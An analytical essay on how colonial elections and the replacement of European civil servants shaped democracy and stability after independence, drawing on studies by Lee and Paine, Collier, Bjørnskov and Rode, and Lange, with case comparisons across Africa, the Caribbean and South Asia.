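Even a willing government usually granted elections only under pressure. *A Theory of Colonial Electoral Institutions* (Lee and Paine 2024) describes three ways colonists could apply it: lobbying, refusing to take part, and revolt. White settlers were well placed to do all three, since a colony's economy often depended on them. Non-Europeans had fewer opportunities, but in some port cities and plantation islands, a middle class educated in the colonizer's language could lobby officials in terms they recognized.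 These campaigns often succeeded, but typically won only a few council seats, elected by a small electorate.

After 1945, anti-colonial rebels were more likely to get foreign help, which made it risky for colonial governments to refuse mass voting. Many colonies therefore got universal suffrage and serious party competition at almost the same time. The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Polyarchy* (1971) that democracy was more secure where competition among a small elite came first. A few hundred lawyers and merchants can learn from experience that losing a council seat is not a disaster, which is harder to learn in a first election that decides who will control the army and the treasury.

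Lee and Paine think early elections protected later democracies mainly by producing organized parties and politicians who were used to competing. A party that has fought several elections has local branches, loyal voters and candidates waiting for their turn. Soldiers who overthrow its government face an organization that can call strikes and refuse to cooperate. The opposition also has less reason to welcome a coup if it expects to win the next election. Within the governing party, ambitious politicians have a reason to stop their leader from making himself president for life.

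### Jamaica and India

Miller's *Elections and Governance* begins its history of colonial Jamaica's elections in 1663, almost three centuries before independence. But the planters interrupted these elections in 1866 by abolishing their own assembly. As Paine explained on the podcast, English settlers were at first the great majority in many West Indian colonies, and they had little to fear from a wider vote until planters brought in large numbers of enslaved Africans.

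Legal and educational reforms after slavery helped a non-white middle class form in the British West Indies. In 1884 Britain let a small, propertied electorate choose nine members of Jamaica's Legislative Council, and in 1899 Alexander Dixon became the first black politician to win one of these seats. The council had limited powers, but contested elections continued from 1884 until independence 78 years later.

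Jamaica's two main parties came much later, out of the labour unrest of the 1930s. Norman Manley helped found the People's National Party in 1938, and Bustamante founded the Jamaica Labour Party in 1943. They fought five general elections under universal suffrage before independence. Bustamante's party won in 1944 and 1949, Manley's in 1955 and 1959, and Bustamante's again in April 1962, four months before the British left. By independence, each party had therefore lost an election and left office. Hundreds of people died in political violence in 1980, but Manley's son Michael left office after losing that year's election.

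Jamaica is good evidence that it helps for parties to have practice losing elections before independence, but its parties never faced a powerful army. Jamaica's defence force was small and was formed only in 1962. Several other Caribbean democracies have no army at all, which may protect them from coups as much as organized parties do.

In India, about 5 million people could vote for provincial councils after 1919, about 30 million after 1935, and about 173 million in the first general election after independence, in 1951–52. English-speaking lawyers and journalists in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras had pressed for representation since the nineteenth century, and in 1885 some of them helped found the Indian National Congress. By independence, Congress had organizations across the country. It won 364 of the 489 seats in 1951–52 and governed until 1977.

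Elections were only one source of Congress's strength. The party created much of its mass organization in 1920, when Gandhi set a low membership fee and the party set up committees down to the village level. It boycotted the elections held that same year. Later elections gave the organization something to do between protest campaigns, but the Indian case is not evidence that voting alone would have built it.

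Pakistan is harder for Lee and Paine to explain, because its politicians came out of the same colonial elections as India's, yet it did not hold a direct national election until 1970, twelve years after its first coup. A difference in parties may explain why the two countries diverged. The Muslim League, which led the campaign for Pakistan, was weak in much of the territory it later governed, and in 1937 it won only two seats in Punjab's provincial assembly. If so, the outcome depended on which parties the elections had produced, and decades of voting did not guarantee strong ones. Burma, which also voted under British rule from 1922, lost its democracy to a coup in 1962, fourteen years after independence.

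### Uganda and Ivory Coast

Uganda had a Legislative Council from 1921, but it had no African members until 1945, when the governor appointed the first three. Africans first elected some of its members in 1958, four years before independence, and Buganda refused to take part. Most people in Buganda also boycotted the general election of 1961, which helped the Democratic Party win. Its leader, Benedicto Kiwanuka, became head of the government.

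A second general election followed in April 1962. According to Cambridge University Press' *‘Operation elections’*, the British were so anxious to hold elections that they agreed to let Buganda run its own. Buganda's parliament then chose the kingdom's members of the national legislature. Those members allied with Milton Obote's Uganda People's Congress, the strongest party outside Buganda, and Kiwanuka lost office. The change of government was peaceful, but Obote's party wanted to run a national state and Buganda wanted to stay largely outside one.

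The alliance collapsed within two years. Obote suspended the constitution in 1966, banned the opposition in 1969 and held no further general election before Idi Amin overthrew him in 1971. The disputed result of the next election, in 1980, helped start a guerrilla war. Ugandans have never replaced a government by voting since independence.

Uganda's experience supports the idea that two or three hurried elections are not enough, but it is less clear that more of them would have solved the problem of Buganda. Counting from 1958, Uganda would have reached Lee and Paine's 15-year threshold in 1973, but additional elections might have deepened the split between the kingdom and the rest of the country. *The History of Elections in Ghana Kenya and Uganda* also warns against treating the outcome as inevitable, because although political competition did close down in these countries, the process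 was unplanned and ordinary voters helped to shape it.

Ivory Coast held elections over a longer period before independence, but they were less competitive. Félix Houphouët-Boigny won a seat in the French Constituent Assembly in 1945, when few Africans could vote, and his Democratic Party began in 1946. French officials repressed the party until he broke with his Communist allies in Paris in 1950, after which they worked with him. A 1956 French law, the *loi-cadre*, introduced universal suffrage. The party won 58 of the 60 seats in the territorial assembly in 1957 and every seat in 1959, the year before independence.

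Ivorians had thus been voting in some form for 15 years by independence, which would put the country on Lee and Paine's dividing line if all elections counted. But Lee and Paine list Ivory Coast among the countries where the governing party quickly dismantled democratic institutions. They count only "minimally competitive" elections, and discount early ones if only some places could vote or if the assembly had practically no power. Such judgments can move a country from one group to the other.

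In *Political Change and Authoritarian Rule* (1977), the political scientist Ruth Berins Collier uses Ivory Coast as an example of a one-party state that began with an election victory. President Félix Houphouët-Boigny stayed in office until he died in 1993, and the country had no successful coup until 1999. Ivory Coast was thus much more stable than Uganda for its first four decades, but for most of that time it was no more democratic.

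### Angola

Portugal, a dictatorship from 1926 to 1974, allowed no meaningful elections in Angola. Opponents could not enter a legislature or build a legal party. They took up arms in 1961, and by the end of the war three rival movements were fighting Portugal. In January 1975 the movements and the new Portuguese government agreed to hold elections before independence that November, but the movements went to war with one another and the elections never took place. One of them, the MPLA, took the capital and declared a one-party state.

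Angola held its first multiparty national elections in 1992. The MPLA won the most votes, its main rival rejected the result, and the civil war resumed for another ten years. The MPLA still governs. *Introduction*, an essay on the political transitions in Angola and Mozambique, describes how the former single parties in both countries adapted to multiparty elections and used them to make their continued rule look legitimate. Elections that start after one movement has won control of the army and the state may do little to weaken its power.

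Lee and Paine find that in other colonies without meaningful elections, rebels or monarchs who controlled the military also built lasting dictatorships. The monarchs, such as Kuwait's, did so without a war of independence. Of the 31 regimes worldwide that began in the colonial era and are still in place, Lee and Paine classify 13 as democracies and 18 as dictatorships.

### Mass voting and the one-party state

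Organized parties could protect a government from its army without protecting democracy. Collier's *Parties, Coups, and Authoritarian Rule* (1978) shows this by comparing 26 countries in tropical Africa that Britain, France or Belgium had ruled. She grouped them by whether and how they became one-party states, then noted which had military coups by 1975.

| How the one-party state began | Former French colonies | Former British colonies | Former Belgian colonies | Had a coup by 1975 |
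|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party won every seat or absorbed its rivals | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 9 |
| The government banned or repressed its rivals | 8 | 4 | 0 | 10 of 12 |
| No one-party state formed | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 of 5 |

In tropical Africa's first fifteen years of independence, parties that had beaten all their rivals at the polls, or merged with them, mostly stayed in power. Almost every country without such a party faced a coup, including four of the five that kept several parties. The fifth, the Gambia, had no army. The most stable governments were therefore usually not the most democratic ones. Ivory Coast, for example, had only one strong party, unlike Jamaica, which had two.

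Collier thinks mass voting helped produce this result in French Africa. A party that was already ahead could use a universal franchise to bring out huge numbers of supporters, and a very high vote gave its rivals reason to join it or give up. No French colony in her data combined high turnout with a weak leading party. In the British colonies, turnout was instead higher where parties were closely matched, and this higher turnout made a one-party state harder to create peacefully.

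The speed of the change made it easier for leaders to abandon competition. In her 1977 chapter, Collier explains that nationalist politicians had wanted elections because winning them proved that they spoke for the people and helped them demand independence. Once in office, they had less use for a system that could remove them, and few institutions or habits stood in their way. Nine of the 26 countries had one-party governments by 1960. Her 1982 book *Regimes in Tropical Africa* (reissued as Collier 2023) describes the episode as an attempt to graft European democratic structures onto African colonies.

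Collier's explanation shows how dominant parties kept control better than it shows why they were dominant. Across only 14 French colonies, the correlation between turnout and dominance is a weak 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. Collier thinks that dominance mostly came first and high turnout followed. Officials also helped some of these parties win. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Martin Rode find that France rigged or otherwise managed the elections in almost all its colonies after 1956, so a landslide may partly reflect which party officials favoured.

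Geography is another possible explanation. Collier noticed that her groups of countries fell into distinct zones, such as the West African coast and the poor, thinly populated interior. Europeans had reached the coast much earlier and changed it more. Regional conditions may have shaped both the parties and what later happened to those parties.

### Fifty years later

Bjørnskov and Rode reach a more hopeful conclusion about late elections. In *Late colonial antecedents of modern democracy*, they examine whether countries that had democratic institutions in their last years as colonies are democracies now. Bjørnskov gives the main result for 75 countries in *Democratic colonies and modern democracy*, a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne.

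| Just before independence | Democracies today | Autocracies today | Share democratic today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| Autocratic | 7 | 29 | 19% |

The gap of 58 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. Bjørnskov and Rode conclude that even late and rudimentary colonial institutions had lasting effects. One very rudimentary institution was Djibouti's council, which in 1950 had ten appointed members, ten chosen by a white electorate and ten chosen by Africans.

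A deliberately minimal definition of democracy, which requires little more than that elections decide who governs, allows colonies and modern states to be rated on the same scale, but it can also make a colony look more democratic than it was. Bjørnskov, who uses such a definition, describes Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, as a "budding democracy", although its literacy test kept out about 85 percent of black adults. Most black children were in school by the 1950s, so he believes the colony would eventually have become fully democratic if Ian Smith's white-minority government had not ended the process. But Smith's party came to power in 1962 by winning an election under those same rules, with the votes of settlers who saw the black electorate growing and chose the party most determined to stop it.

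The results look hard to reconcile with Lee's remark that last-minute elections had virtually no effect. Some of the difference arises because Bjørnskov and Rode put a colony with 80 years of elections in the same group as one with five, as long as both were democratic at the end of colonial rule. Jamaica and its neighbours could therefore account for much of their result.

If late elections made no difference, the late starters among the 39 democratic colonies would have done no better than the autocratic colonies, of which 19 percent are democracies today. At least 28 of the 30 surviving or restored democracies would then have to be early starters. That is possible, since many small Caribbean states had early elections, but it would mean that at most two were late starters like Ghana, which is a democracy today and held its first general election in 1951, six years before independence.

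The two studies also measure democracy at different times. Lee and Paine find that few colonies with short electoral experience were democratic within ten years of independence, but that some became democratic after the Cold War. Bjørnskov and Rode look only at the beginning and end of the period. They count a country as a success if it held free elections in 1957, spent most of the next 35 years under one-party or military rule and then returned to democracy. Lee and Paine count the same country as an early failure. Lee and Paine find 13 unbroken democracies, while Bjørnskov and Rode find 30 successes. The studies differ in their definitions and in the countries they cover, but many of the 30 had probably lost democracy and recovered it.

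### Whether late elections eased a return to democracy

Even a brief experience of elections could have lasting effects after a coup. Former politicians might remember how to run a campaign, and voters might remember having had a choice. Dias argues in *Patterns of Late colonialism and Democratization in Africa* that this legacy was crucial in determining which African countries democratized successfully in the 1990s. He points out that almost all African countries held elections again between 1989 and 1995, but most of these transitions soon failed or proved cosmetic, so pressure from abroad cannot explain why a few lasted.

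Ghana fits this argument well. It had four successful coups between 1966 and 1981, but since it restored multiparty elections in 1992, the governing party has lost an election and left office four times. One of its two main parties, the New Patriotic Party, traces its origins to Nkrumah's opponents in the 1940s and 1950s. Jerry Rawlings, the officer who led the last coup, founded the other in 1992.

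Benin and its neighbour Togo, both under French rule until 1960, allow a closer test. According to Bjørnskov and Rode, Benin, then called Dahomey, was apparently the only French colony where officials did not manage the elections. Its first years after independence were still chaotic. Collier counts six coups between 1963 and 1972, and five constitutions and ten presidents in about fifteen years. After nearly two decades of dictatorship, Benin then became the first of the region's French-speaking countries to vote out its president. Its record has since worsened, and no opposition party could take part in the 2019 parliamentary election.

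Togo also had a fair late election, which the United Nations supervised in 1958 and the opposition won. Collier describes how the new government then changed the rules for the 1961 election so that only one party could win seats, and how the opposition's candidates were disqualified for filing too late. Soldiers overthrew the government in 1963, and the army commander Gnassingbé Eyadéma seized power in 1967. Protesters forced him to accept a national conference in 1991, as had happened in Benin, but he used the army to regain control, and his family still rules. Togo and Benin each had one free election before independence but quite different results thirty years later, so what the army did in 1991 probably mattered more than what voters had learned in the 1950s.

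Bjørnskov counts Sudan among the exceptions. It held elections in 1953, became independent in 1956 and had a coup in 1958. Civilians restored elected government in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, perhaps more easily because of the earlier elections, but soldiers overthrew it both times.

Countries without colonial elections have also become democracies. Of Portugal's five African colonies, Cape Verde and São Tomé and Príncipe voted out their ruling parties in 1991, and Freedom House rated both "free" in its 2025 report. Among Collier's 26 countries, nearly all of which had voted before independence, only Ghana and Senegal had that rating. Both former Portuguese colonies are small island countries, which may explain their success better than anything Portugal did or failed to do, but they are still evidence against the claim that a country needed colonial elections to democratize later.

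A fair test would examine only countries that lost democracy or never had it, and check whether those with late elections were more likely to become lasting democracies after 1990. Lee and Paine's earlier work on empires gives one reason to doubt that they were. Britain held competitive elections more consistently than most other powers, yet its former colonies lost most of their democratic advantage after the Cold War. If late elections had greatly helped countries return to democracy, that advantage should have grown then. Other countries may have caught up for unrelated reasons, however, so this does not rule out a modest effect.

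### Whether civic strength came first

Even a perfect correlation between early elections and later democracy would not prove that the elections were responsible. Colonies with newspapers, unions and a confident middle class could press harder for the vote, and the same groups could defend democracy after independence. This problem is serious because Lee and Paine themselves say that such groups were often the reason a colony got early elections. Civic strength would then be a confounder, and early elections might be more a sign of it than a cause of later democracy.

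In Trinidad, elections and local political organisation were closely linked. The legislature had no elected members until 1925, after local reformers and a workers' association had campaigned for them and a British minister had visited to hear their case. Barbados had kept an elected assembly since 1639. Although their elections began almost three centuries apart, both islands have been stable democracies since independence in the 1960s. This is consistent with the idea that a few decades of elections are enough, but equally with the view that the stability came mostly from active unions and middle-class associations, which both islands had by the 1930s.

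*Colonial Democratic Legacies* (Wilkinson and Onorato 2014) measures how electoral institutions varied within each empire and over time. It finds that a colony's experience with elections is a good predictor of whether its democracy later took hold, even when those elections fell far short of full democracy. Comparing British colonies with one another rules out British rule in general as the explanation, but it does not rule out differences in civic strength, which existed even between British colonies such as Trinidad and Uganda.

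Elections that local people did little to bring about are more informative. The French law of 1956 gave universal suffrage to colonies with strong and weak civic movements alike. All 14 in Collier's study became one-party states, which suggests that voting by itself did not build democracy. But these elections were also late, and officials managed most of them, so their failure could be due to the lack of local pressure, the timing or the official interference.

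White voters elected members of Southern Rhodesia's legislature from 1899 and Kenya's from 1920, because settlers had the influence to demand it. Each colony held such elections for more than 40 years, but neither country has been a stable democracy since majority rule. This rules out the simplest version of the theory, that any legislature teaches a whole country to be democratic. Most Africans in both colonies could not vote for most of this period, so they had little chance to learn from the elections.

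Portugal's refusal to hold elections also had little to do with how well organized its subjects were. In the late nineteenth century, African and mixed-race writers in Luanda, Angola's capital, published their own newspapers and criticized the government, as did their counterparts in Lagos. Lagos got elected seats in Nigeria's Legislative Council in 1922. In the same decade, Portugal's new dictatorship suppressed what remained of Luanda's independent press and associations. A strong civic movement could therefore win elections only if the government was willing to hold them, and an unwilling government could destroy the movement. Early elections in one or two cities did not protect Nigeria from its first coup in 1966, six years after independence.

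## Civil services and the replacement of European officials

When Nigeria became independent in 1960, its elected ministers still depended on about 2,000 permanent British officials. This was common in British Africa, where politicians usually won office before many Africans had reached the top of the civil service. Kwame Nkrumah told the Gold Coast's legislature in 1953 that political advance had "outstripped the Africanisation of the Public Service" (reprinted in Hansard, 1953). Administrative preparation therefore needs to be tested separately from political preparation, by checking whether colonies with more local people in senior posts at independence were more stable, more democratic or better run afterwards.

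### Grades and races

Few posts in a colonial civil service were senior. Tanganyika, the mainland of today's Tanzania, had about 37,000 posts at independence in 1961, and 89 percent of them were clerical or subordinate. The remaining grades were, in ascending order, executive and technical, administrative and professional, and "super scale", which had 349 posts. The top two grades made up less than 5 percent of all posts. Gelase Mutahaba's *The Effect of Changes in the Tanzanian Public Service System upon Administrative Productivity* reports that top salaries were more than 30 times the lowest.

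In East Africa, race largely determined a civil servant's grade. Europeans held the top posts, Asians the middle ones and Africans the bottom ones, as Vinnai describes in *The Creation of an African Civil Service in Kenya* (1974). Asians were only 2 percent of Kenya's population, but in 1961 they held over 40 percent of the posts that required at least a secondary education. Pay also depended on race, even among people with the same qualifications. The Holmes Report of 1948, an official inquiry into East African civil services, defended this by calling Africans "markedly inferior" to equally qualified Asians in judgement and sense of responsibility. The Gold Coast had a simpler division between a junior service staffed entirely by Africans and a senior branch consisting mainly of expatriates, according to *Lidbury Recommendations*, a pamphlet on a later inquiry there.

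Oliver Lyttelton, the Colonial Secretary, told Parliament in February 1953 that only the supply of suitable candidates limited African appointments in the Gold Coast and Nigeria (Hansard). Qualified Africans were scarce, but colonial governments were largely responsible for this because they had decided how many secondary schools to build. In Kenya in 1958, only 13 percent of the children who finished eight years of primary school could find a place in a secondary school. Tanganyika had 21 graduates at independence, 11 of them African (Wangwe and Bourguignon 2023, *Challenges of the Civil Service*).

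Officials also passed over educated Africans, which lack of schooling doesn't explain. In West Africa in the 1930s, First found, the British were upgrading junior posts that Africans had held to give them to expatriates. Vinnai thinks the main obstacle in Kenya was the white settlers, most of whom could not stand the idea of an African with executive powers. During the Mau Mau revolt of the 1950s, the government was unwilling to antagonize them. In 1960, after some 65 years of British rule, 5 of the 228 officers in Kenya ranked district officer or above were African.

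### Training successors and paying off the British

Replacement of European officials usually became serious only when independence was in sight. Nigeria reserved its senior posts for British officials until a committee under Hugh Foot recommended a change in 1948, as Aly explains in *The Nigerianization of the private and public sectors (1948-1980)*. Nigerians began entering the service in substantial numbers only around 1954, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Report on Nigerian Independence* (1960). The Gold Coast began recruiting only Africans to its administrative service in the summer of 1951, a few months after Nkrumah's first election victory. In March 1952, only 5 of its 98 administrative officers in the field were African (Hansard, 1952). Kenya opened a training institute for senior officials in July 1961, after a constitutional conference in London decided on rapid localization.

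This timing counts against the view that these colonies needed longer to prepare. Kenya had far too few trained officials in 1963, and ten years of determined training would have produced many more, but the colonial government had already had decades to train them and had hardly tried. If it started only because independence was approaching, setting the date at 1973 might just have delayed the training.

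Governments trained successors by paying for degrees abroad, running crash courses for junior staff, and creating training posts in which Africans could learn senior work before taking it over. From 1960, an American scholarship programme also offered African students places at 213 colleges and universities. Governments changed the rules for filling vacancies as well. Julius Nyerere, then Tanganyika's chief minister, announced that every vacancy would go to someone recruited locally, with Africans having first claim, and that the government would consider outsiders only if no suitable Tanganyikan was available.

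The departing officials had expected a full career, so they wanted compensation for losing it. In 1953 Nkrumah promised that by July 1954 overseas officers would be able to retire early with an allowance on top of their pensions. He also promised that a scheme of lump-sum payments would follow within two years, and he guaranteed the terms of service of officers who stayed. He was trying to prevent a sudden exodus, but the generous payments also gave officers a reason to leave.

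These compensation schemes were expensive for new states. Vinnai reports that Kenya's scheme covered about 3,020 expatriates and cost £35.5 million between 1962 and 1969. Kenya had to provide £21.7 million of this, and Britain lent it part of the money. In 1963/64, the year of independence, compensation took 8 percent of government spending.

The number of British officials who stayed on varied a lot. The British government gave Parliament its best estimates for West Africa in July 1962 (Hansard 1962).

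| Government | Permanent British officers at independence | Still serving in July 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana (independent March 1957) | 580 | 30 |
| Nigeria, federal government (October 1960) | 870 | 555 |
| Nigeria, Northern Region | 900 | 640 |
| Nigeria, Eastern Region | 105 | 90 |
| Nigeria, Western Region | 135 | 110 |
| Sierra Leone (April 1961) | 250 | 115 |

Ghana had been independent for much longer than the others by then, which explains part of the difference. The table also leaves out foreigners on fixed contracts, so Ghana may still have employed many more than 30 British officials.

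Every British colony in Africa became independent with the same constitutional protection against political interference in its civil service, but some governments respected this protection much more than others. In *Copying informal institutions* (2017), the economist Valentin Seidler connects the difference to how many British officers stayed after independence. He uses the officers' compensation payments as a natural experiment, since the payments affected their decisions to stay or leave. Retired officers told him that a longer British presence had helped local colleagues accept the imported rules.

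Retired officers have an obvious reason to believe this. Compensation is also an imperfect experiment if the governments that most wanted a neutral civil service also tried hardest to keep their British staff. Even if Seidler is right, his result would support hiring foreign officials after independence, which any new government could do, but would not show that independence should have come later.

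### Five African countries

The table is only a rough guide because no two of the available figures cover quite the same thing. The Tanganyikan figures, for example, are for citizens, some of whom were Asian or European. An official told the United Nations Trusteeship Council in July 1961 that Tanganyika's long-term aim was localization, which could include Asian and European citizens, but that the immediate emphasis had to be on Africans because so few of them held the higher posts.

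| Country | Local staff around independence | Later replacement | Later regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana (1957) | 5 of 98 field administrators in 1952 | 30 permanent British officers left by 1962 | One-party state in 1964, coup in 1966 |
| Nigeria (1960) | 2,010 permanent British officers still in post | 1,395 left by 1962 | Coups in 1966, civil war from 1967 to 1970 |
| Tanganyika (1961) | 26% of senior and middle posts in 1961 | 94% by 1972 | One-party state from 1965, no successful coup |
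| Kenya (1963) | 10% of posts needing higher education in 1961 | Nearly all administrative posts by 1965 | One party from 1969 to 1991, no successful coup |
| Botswana (1966) | 25% of senior and middle posts in 1964 | 67% by 1977 | Competitive elections throughout |

Botswana and Tanganyika began with almost the same share of local officials, but Botswana replaced its foreigners much more slowly. Seidler explains in *Colonial Legacy and Institutional Development* that Botswana's leaders resisted public pressure to go faster because they did not want standards to fall. He says its administration grew by 20 percent a year after independence. If it grew at anything close to that rate, Botswana must have had more foreign officials in 1977 than in 1964, even though their share had fallen from 75 to 33 percent. It was still recruiting foreigners for new posts.

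Tanzania gave nearly all its new posts to citizens. Between 1961 and 1972, the number of foreigners in senior and middle posts fell by about 2,500, while the number of citizens rose by about 10,800. More than three quarters of the citizens' gains therefore came from the growth of the service rather than the departure of Europeans.

Botswana now has some of the most effective institutions in Africa, while Tanzania's civil service deteriorated. Tanzania Africanized its service quickly, and only 20 percent of its administrative officers had a university education in 1968. Mutahaba, writing a few years later, agreed that inefficiency had increased but thought the shortage of degrees explained little of this, because most of the work was repetitive and took practice more than education. He put more of the blame on badly allocated staff, on officials who found jobs for their relatives, and above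 all on cuts in senior officials' benefits, which left them with little reason to work hard.

Wangwe and Bourguignon emphasize that from 1967 the ruling party made the main policy decisions and expected civil servants to carry them out. In 1974 it decided on a national irrigation drive without asking them for technical advice. The following year, the agriculture ministry thought the country had about 56,000 hectares under irrigation, while party headquarters thought it had 133,000. Better-trained officials could have corrected the number, but they could not have made the party listen to them.

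Botswana had other advantages too. Its first president, Seretse Khama, was heir to the chieftainship of its largest tribe, most of its people regarded themselves as ethnically similar, and prospectors found rich diamond deposits soon after independence. Slow localization may have helped, but diamond revenue could pay for foreign engineers and accountants whom a poorer government might not have been able to afford.

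Ghana and Nigeria offer less support for slow replacement. Nigeria still had more than two thirds of its permanent British officers in 1962 and Ghana had almost none, yet soldiers overthrew both governments within six weeks of each other in early 1966.

In Nigeria, deciding which Nigerians would replace British officials was as difficult as deciding how soon. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Eastern and Western Regions had started earlier and were well ahead by 1960, while the North and the federal government were far from finished. Northern leaders feared that better-educated southerners would fill the vacancies, and often preferred to hire foreigners on contract. More and earlier training in the North could have reduced this problem, but colonial governments had let schooling there fall far behind. Kenya had a milder version of this dispute, in which other groups suspected that Kikuyus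 held too many senior posts.

Five countries are too few to establish a rule, and no dataset seems to exist that would allow a proper test. Such a test would need the share of senior posts held by local people at independence in several dozen former colonies, counted the same way in each. The closest dataset, described in Seidler's *Institutional copying in the 20th century* (2017), has biographical entries for over 14,000 senior British officers in 54 colonies between 1939 and 1966. It shows who the British officers were and where they served, but not what share of senior posts local people held. Extreme cases are easier to judge. Only three of the Belgian Congo's roughly 5,000 senior officials were Congolese at independence in 1960, which very likely did harm.

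### Magistrates' courts and chiefs' courts

Large comparisons do exist for the related question of what kind of state the British left behind. The sociologist Matthew Lange argues that direct rule required a central bureaucracy that operated across the whole territory, which independent governments could then use to run schools and clinics. Like Mamdani, he thinks indirect rule let chiefs dominate their subjects, and he adds that it left the central government weak.

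Lange measures indirect rule by the share of a colony's court cases that customary courts heard. A colony where chiefs' courts heard 80 of every 100 cases, and British-style courts heard the rest, scores 80 percent. This is a sensible measure because colonial governments counted court cases, and because chiefs with judicial powers usually had other powers too.

*British Colonial Legacies and Political Development* (Lange 2004) compared 33 former British colonies and found that those ruled more indirectly had much worse political development after independence, even with controls for other factors. Lange's later book, *Lineages of Despotism and Development*, extended the comparison to 39 colonies. According to Georg Schäfer's 2010 review, colonies with more indirect rule had lower scores for governance and democracy, lower incomes, less schooling and higher infant mortality. The link held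 when Lange excluded settler colonies and controlled for precolonial conditions, and it grew stronger in the decades after independence. This does not conflict with the fading of the general British advantage, because Lange compares British colonies with one another.

His measure captures the kind of rule and, to some extent, its depth, since a colony with few British courts probably had few British officials outside the towns. It does not measure how long colonial rule lasted. A territory where chiefs heard nine tenths of the cases in both 1935 and 1955 would have the same score in both years, despite twenty more years of colonial rule. Sierra Leone had both kinds of rule, since Britain governed Freetown, on the coast, as a colony from 1808 and ruled the interior through chiefs from 1896.

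Longer British rule was often more direct. Britain governed its long-held Caribbean islands directly and most of its later African colonies through chiefs. Huntington's pattern may therefore be partly an effect of direct rule. If so, officials who wanted to prepare a colony should have changed how they governed it instead of staying longer.

However, Britain didn't assign direct rule at random. On the plantation islands, most people descended from slaves or indentured labourers whom Europeans had brought there, so there were no chiefs to rule through. In much of Africa, the British ruled through existing kingdoms. Lange controls for some of these differences, but 39 colonies are too few to control for them all. His more recent book, *Legacies of British Rule*, gives more weight to precolonial states. It argues that governments in places with large, old states often tried to build a nation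 around the dominant community and excluded smaller ones, which contributed to civil wars over self-rule.

Other researchers doubt that indirect rule was so harmful. The African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change?* summarizes research finding that indirect rule through precolonial institutions made local governments more capable and more accountable. In those areas, education increased more where the soil suited cash crops, which local governments could tax. One number for a whole colony cannot show these differences between districts. Indirect rule may also have strengthened some local governments while leaving the national one weak.

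Two of the colonies Lange studied most closely are exceptions to his general finding. Guyana did badly after direct rule, and Botswana did well after indirect rule. Schäfer notes that both changed course around independence. Botswana's new government reduced the chiefs' powers and built up a central administration, partly with the foreign officials it had kept. A country could therefore build an effective bureaucracy after the British left.

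### Able officials under autocratic governments

Lange's outcomes include both governance and democracy, but the trained bureaucracy that von der Mehden valued did not always bring the two together.

Ghana had a competent and fairly neutral civil service while its democracy was weakening. Austin's *The Ghana Government* (1959) describes the country two years after independence, when British and African officials still worked side by side under a public service commission. Some of the most senior Africans probably disliked much of what Nkrumah's party stood for, yet the party let them do their work. But it had banned regional, religious and tribal parties at the end of 1957 and was extending its control over the trade unions and the farmers' organizations. Neutral officials carry out the lawful orders of whoever is in office, so their neutrality did not protect the opposition from a parliament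 that kept changing the law.

The civil service did not protect Nkrumah from a coup. In 1959 Austin saw no danger of a military junta, but soldiers overthrew the government seven years later.

Kenya is better evidence that a strong bureaucracy can help a government survive. Vinnai cites several scholars who thought Kenya's bureaucracy was more mature and powerful than its political institutions, partly because the ruling party was poorly organized. He also points out that Africanization had changed the people in the civil service but not its structure. After independence, provincial officials kept order for an African president as they had for a British governor. The country avoided a successful coup, but for more than two decades its voters could not choose another party.

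### India and Pakistan

In 1947 India and Pakistan divided the Indian Civil Service, an elite of about a thousand officers who ran the districts and held most of the top posts in the provincial and central governments. Candidates had to pass a competitive examination, which Britain held only in London until 1922. In 1924 a royal commission recommended that Indians make up half the service within fifteen years, and by 1947 they were slightly more than half. India had therefore been training its senior officials for more than twenty years, unlike Kenya. When Nkrumah explained in 1953 why the Gold Coast would need British staff for longer, he said India, Pakistan and Ceylon had become independent with largely indigenous services.

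India and Pakistan shared a legal system, and both used an amended version of the Government of India Act of 1935 until they had written their own constitutions. India finished its constitution within three years of independence, while Pakistan took almost nine.

In Pakistan, former officials did much to end parliamentary government. Ghulam Muhammad, who had made his career in government finance, became governor-general in 1951. He dismissed the prime minister in April 1953, although the government had just passed its budget, and dissolved the constituent assembly in October 1954. His successor, Iskander Mirza, had been an officer in the Indian Political Service, which handled relations with the princes and the frontier tribes. Mirza abolished the constitution and declared martial law in October 1958, and the army commander, Ayub Khan, removed him within three weeks. In India, officials with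 the same training continued to take orders from elected ministers, so their training cannot explain why the two countries diverged.

The difference between the parties, already visible in the 1937 elections, explains more. In *The Promise of Power* (2013), the political scientist Maya Tudor argues that Congress had a stronger organization and a clearer programme than the Muslim League, whose landowning leaders had united mainly to protect their position. The League's two main leaders also died soon after independence, Muhammad Ali Jinnah in 1948 and Liaquat Ali Khan by assassination in 1951. In the 1954 provincial election in East Bengal, where most Pakistanis lived, the League won about 10 of 309 seats. When Ghulam Muhammad dismissed a prime minister, no party was strong enough to organize much resistance, whereas in India Congress had committees in every district that would have opposed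 such a move.

Pakistan's army was also stronger in relation to the rest of the state. The country received about a third of British India's army but less than a fifth of its population, and within months it was fighting India over Kashmir. Defence took more than half of the central government's spending in most of its early years. This helps explain why Ayub Khan could remove Mirza so easily. But parliamentary government had been in serious trouble since 1953, five years before the army began to rule openly in 1958.

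Partition was a much greater shock for Pakistan than for India. Each country took in about seven million refugees, but they made up roughly a tenth of Pakistan's population and only 2 percent of India's. India kept the capital and its ministries, while Pakistan had to set up a central government in Karachi almost from nothing. The Indian Civil Service had only about a hundred Muslim officers, most of whom chose Pakistan, so British officials filled many of the gaps. Three of Pakistan's first four provincial governors were British, and a British general commanded its army until 1951, two years longer than in India. If a longer British presence increased respect for political neutrality, as Seidler's interviews suggest, Pakistan should have had the advantage.

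The shock of partition is not a complete explanation, though. Indian Punjab also suffered mass killing and took in huge numbers of refugees, yet it voted in India's first general election less than five years later. Indian Punjab had the support of an intact national government and national party, and partition was probably so damaging to Pakistan because Pakistan had neither.

Pakistan's officials also had a particular reason to avoid elections. Bengalis were a majority of the population, but hardly any were senior civil servants or army officers. A fair national election could have given them control over both the civil service and the army. Pakistan was due to hold its first one within months when Mirza declared martial law in 1958. When the election was held in 1970, a Bengali party won a majority and the army refused to let it govern. In the war that followed, East Bengal became independent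 as Bangladesh. More years of British training might have relieved the shortage of officials in Karachi but would not have made those officials more willing to give up power to Bengal.

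## Whether a slower withdrawal left more stable states

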